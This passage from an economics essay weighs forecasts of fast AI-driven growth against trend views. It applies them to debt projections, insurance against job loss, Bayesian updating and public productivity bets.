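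For 2025–2029, a weight between 1 and 10 percent on the fast view seems defensible. The lower half is easier to defend because growth would have to speed up a lot in the three remaining years. The sceptic is right that nobody can narrow the range much further, so the practical question is whether a particular decision would change between 1 and 10 percent.

### Two users of the same forecast

A budget office wants to project the national debt as a share of GDP. The ratio follows

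next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + deficit before interest

Suppose, using invented numbers, that debt equals 100 percent of GDP, the real interest rate is 2 percent and the deficit before interest is 2 percent of GDP each year. After ten years, debt would be 115 percent of GDP with annual growth of 2.5 percent, 120 percent with growth of 2 percent and 72 percent with growth of 8 percent.

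The 5 percent chance of the fast case deserves almost no influence on the main projection, because it lowers the average by only about 2 points. Ordinary uncertainty matters much more. Growth one standard deviation lower or higher, at 1.3 or 3.7 percent, gives debt of 128 or 103 percent. This example leaves out the extra tax revenue and higher interest rates that faster growth would probably bring. The office can use the economists' median, show the range, and put the fast case in a separate scenario.

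The office should worry more about the half point that economists seem to expect from AI, which is worth about 5 points of debt in the example. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that CBO added a productivity adjustment for AI to its baseline for the first time in February 2026, and that people are counting on such gains to offset the cost of trade barriers and lower immigration. CBO's adjustment of 0.1 points a year lowers debt in the example by only about 1 percent of GDP after ten years. A government that budgeted for the larger gain and didn't get it would have to cut spending or raise taxes later, whereas an unexpected boom would only leave it with more money than planned. This is a reason to lean towards the official forecasts when committing money.

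A government deciding how much to insure against mass job loss should use the extreme scenario rather than the median one, in which growth is about 2.5 percent and most people keep their jobs. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping office and professional workers' incomes where they would have been without AI would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together.

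The country could afford that, because GDP would be about a third larger. The difficulty would be moving the money from owners of capital to people without work, quickly and on a scale with no precedent. Insurance in this case means preparing the laws and payment systems, which is much cheaper than saving up the money. Suppose the preparation costs 0.1 percent of GDP and would prevent hardship worth 3 percent of GDP if the extreme scenario happened (again invented). It is worth doing if the chance of the scenario is above

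0.1 / 3 ≈ 3.3 percent

Preparing is worthwhile if the fast view gets a weight of 5 percent but not if it gets 2 percent. The threshold is in the middle of the defensible range, so this government can't avoid the argument about how much weight the fast view deserves. If the preparation cost a quarter as much, the threshold would be 0.8 percent and the argument wouldn't affect the decision.

GDP growth is also the wrong thing for this government to watch. Korinek and colleagues describe a variant in which AI spreads as in their middle scenario but mostly replaces workers and creates no new tasks for them, while capital expands slowly. GDP in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, which implies growth of about 3.4 percent a year over 2025–2029. Despite this strong growth, total labour income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP, and protecting office and professional workers would use up 84 percent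 of the gains.

The survey has some direct evidence on job loss. The economists' pooled forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI progress give a 14.3 percent chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults will be working or looking for work, compared with about 62 percent now. The economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14 percent, so the overall chance of such a drop is about 2 percent, before counting the other two scenarios. The panel's median member expects nothing like this, but an insurer should still take these forecasts more seriously than the 2.5 percent.

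### When to change the weights

A user should decide in advance how evidence will move her, because it is easy to explain away any single result afterwards. Suppose she gives 80 percent to a trend view, in which five-year growth averages 2.5 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2. She gives 20 percent to a fast view with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 2. This fast view is much milder than the extreme scenario and close to Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent, so it can reasonably have a higher weight. By Bayes' rule,

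new odds on the fast view = old odds × (probability density of the result under the fast view ÷ its density under the trend view)

If growth is 3.5 percent, the density is 0.15 under the fast view and 0.23 under the trend view. Her odds on the fast view then fall from 0.25 to 0.16, a probability of 14 percent.

| Observed five-year growth | Weight on the fast view afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4% |
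| 2.5% | 6% |
| 3.5% | 14% |
| 4.5% | 37% |
| 5.5% | 77% |

Growth of 3.5 percent counts against the fast view, even though it is a full point above the trend forecast. Misses of one point are common under the trend view, and 3.5 percent is 1.5 points short of the 5 percent expected under the fast view. The weight on the fast view rises only if growth is above about 3.9 percent.

A single good year should move her less than a five-year average. One-year forecasts typically miss by about 1.8 points, so she should widen the trend view's range to 1.8 points and the fast view's to perhaps 2.5. One year of 4.5 percent growth then raises her weight on the fast view from 20 percent to 25 percent, compared with 37 percent if growth averages 4.5 percent over five years.

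The five-year figure won't arrive until 2030, which is late for most decisions. Anton Korinek, quoted in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, its use and its productivity gains are growing. Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom is less hopeful, noting in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026) that explosive growth and growth held back by weak links will be hard to tell apart for many years.

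Korinek and Bloom can both be right, because Korinek is talking about inputs and Bloom about long-run paths. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027, so GDP figures before then will do little to show which scenario is unfolding, but the inputs diverge earlier. In their model, people now use AI for about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. Its equations imply that by the start of 2028 this share will be about 2 percent in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. Surveys of how much work people do with AI are therefore more useful than GDP for revising the weights before 2030. Even a share of 7.5 percent would not show that the weak links had gone, which is Bloom's point.

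Productivity figures also need care because the recent pickup owes much to investment, and RAND warns that a temporary investment surge can give a misleading picture of the long-term trend. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the most prominent optimists, estimated that productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025 and said that several more periods of such growth would be needed to confirm a trend, according to Fortune (2026). Productivity grew 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

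The insurer should have a separate rule based on workers' share of business output, which was 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share has been falling for decades, so the record low isn't evidence of an AI effect by itself, but a fall of several more points within two or three years would be.

### Two bets

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon, who was sceptical about the 1990s boom. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a friend and co-author of Brynjolfsson, gives the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if private nonfarm business productivity grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought that was a high target, since growth had averaged 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson expected AI to spread through almost every industry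 after a slow start while firms reorganised.

Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported on the wager after productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2024. Brynjolfsson is still ahead. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, so Gordon needs it to grow less than about 0.8 percent a year for the remaining three and a quarter years to win. If trend growth is 1.8 percent and yearly growth varies around it by 1.5 points, he has about an 11 percent chance. In August, before the strong third quarter, the 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance. That estimate seems too low, though a recession or a large data revision could still let Gordon win.

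We would learn little about AI from a win for Brynjolfsson. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent, so 1.8 percent is a smaller increase than it looked to Gordon. The trend view already gives Brynjolfsson an 89 percent chance of winning, and the fast view makes him nearly certain to win, so a win would raise a 20 percent weight on the fast view only to about 22 percent. A win for Gordon would be much more informative because it would nearly rule out the fast view.

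The wager between Moll, MacAskill and others, on whether output per person will rise 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033, has the opposite weakness. Such a year would be very unlikely even under a fast view centred on 5 percent growth, so a win for Moll's side would be evidence only against the most dramatic forecasts and wouldn't help in choosing between 2.5 and 5 percent. A win for MacAskill's side would settle the matter, and the bet would pay out as soon as official data showed the rise. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* specifies that later revisions can't reopen the bet and that only humans count as population, even if statisticians decide to include AI systems.

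The bet's odds are a poor guide to how much weight to give fast growth. Its break-even probability is 20 percent only if a dollar is worth the same whoever wins, and the stakes rise with consumer prices but not with incomes. If people are much richer in the fast-growth world and a dollar is worth half as much to them, the optimists would need to believe the chance of fast growth is above one in three to expect to gain from the bet. Moll could think the chance was as high as 30 percent and still expect to come out ahead. MacAskill's winnings, however, would go to charities that work on AI safety and similar risks, where a dollar might be worth as much as ever.
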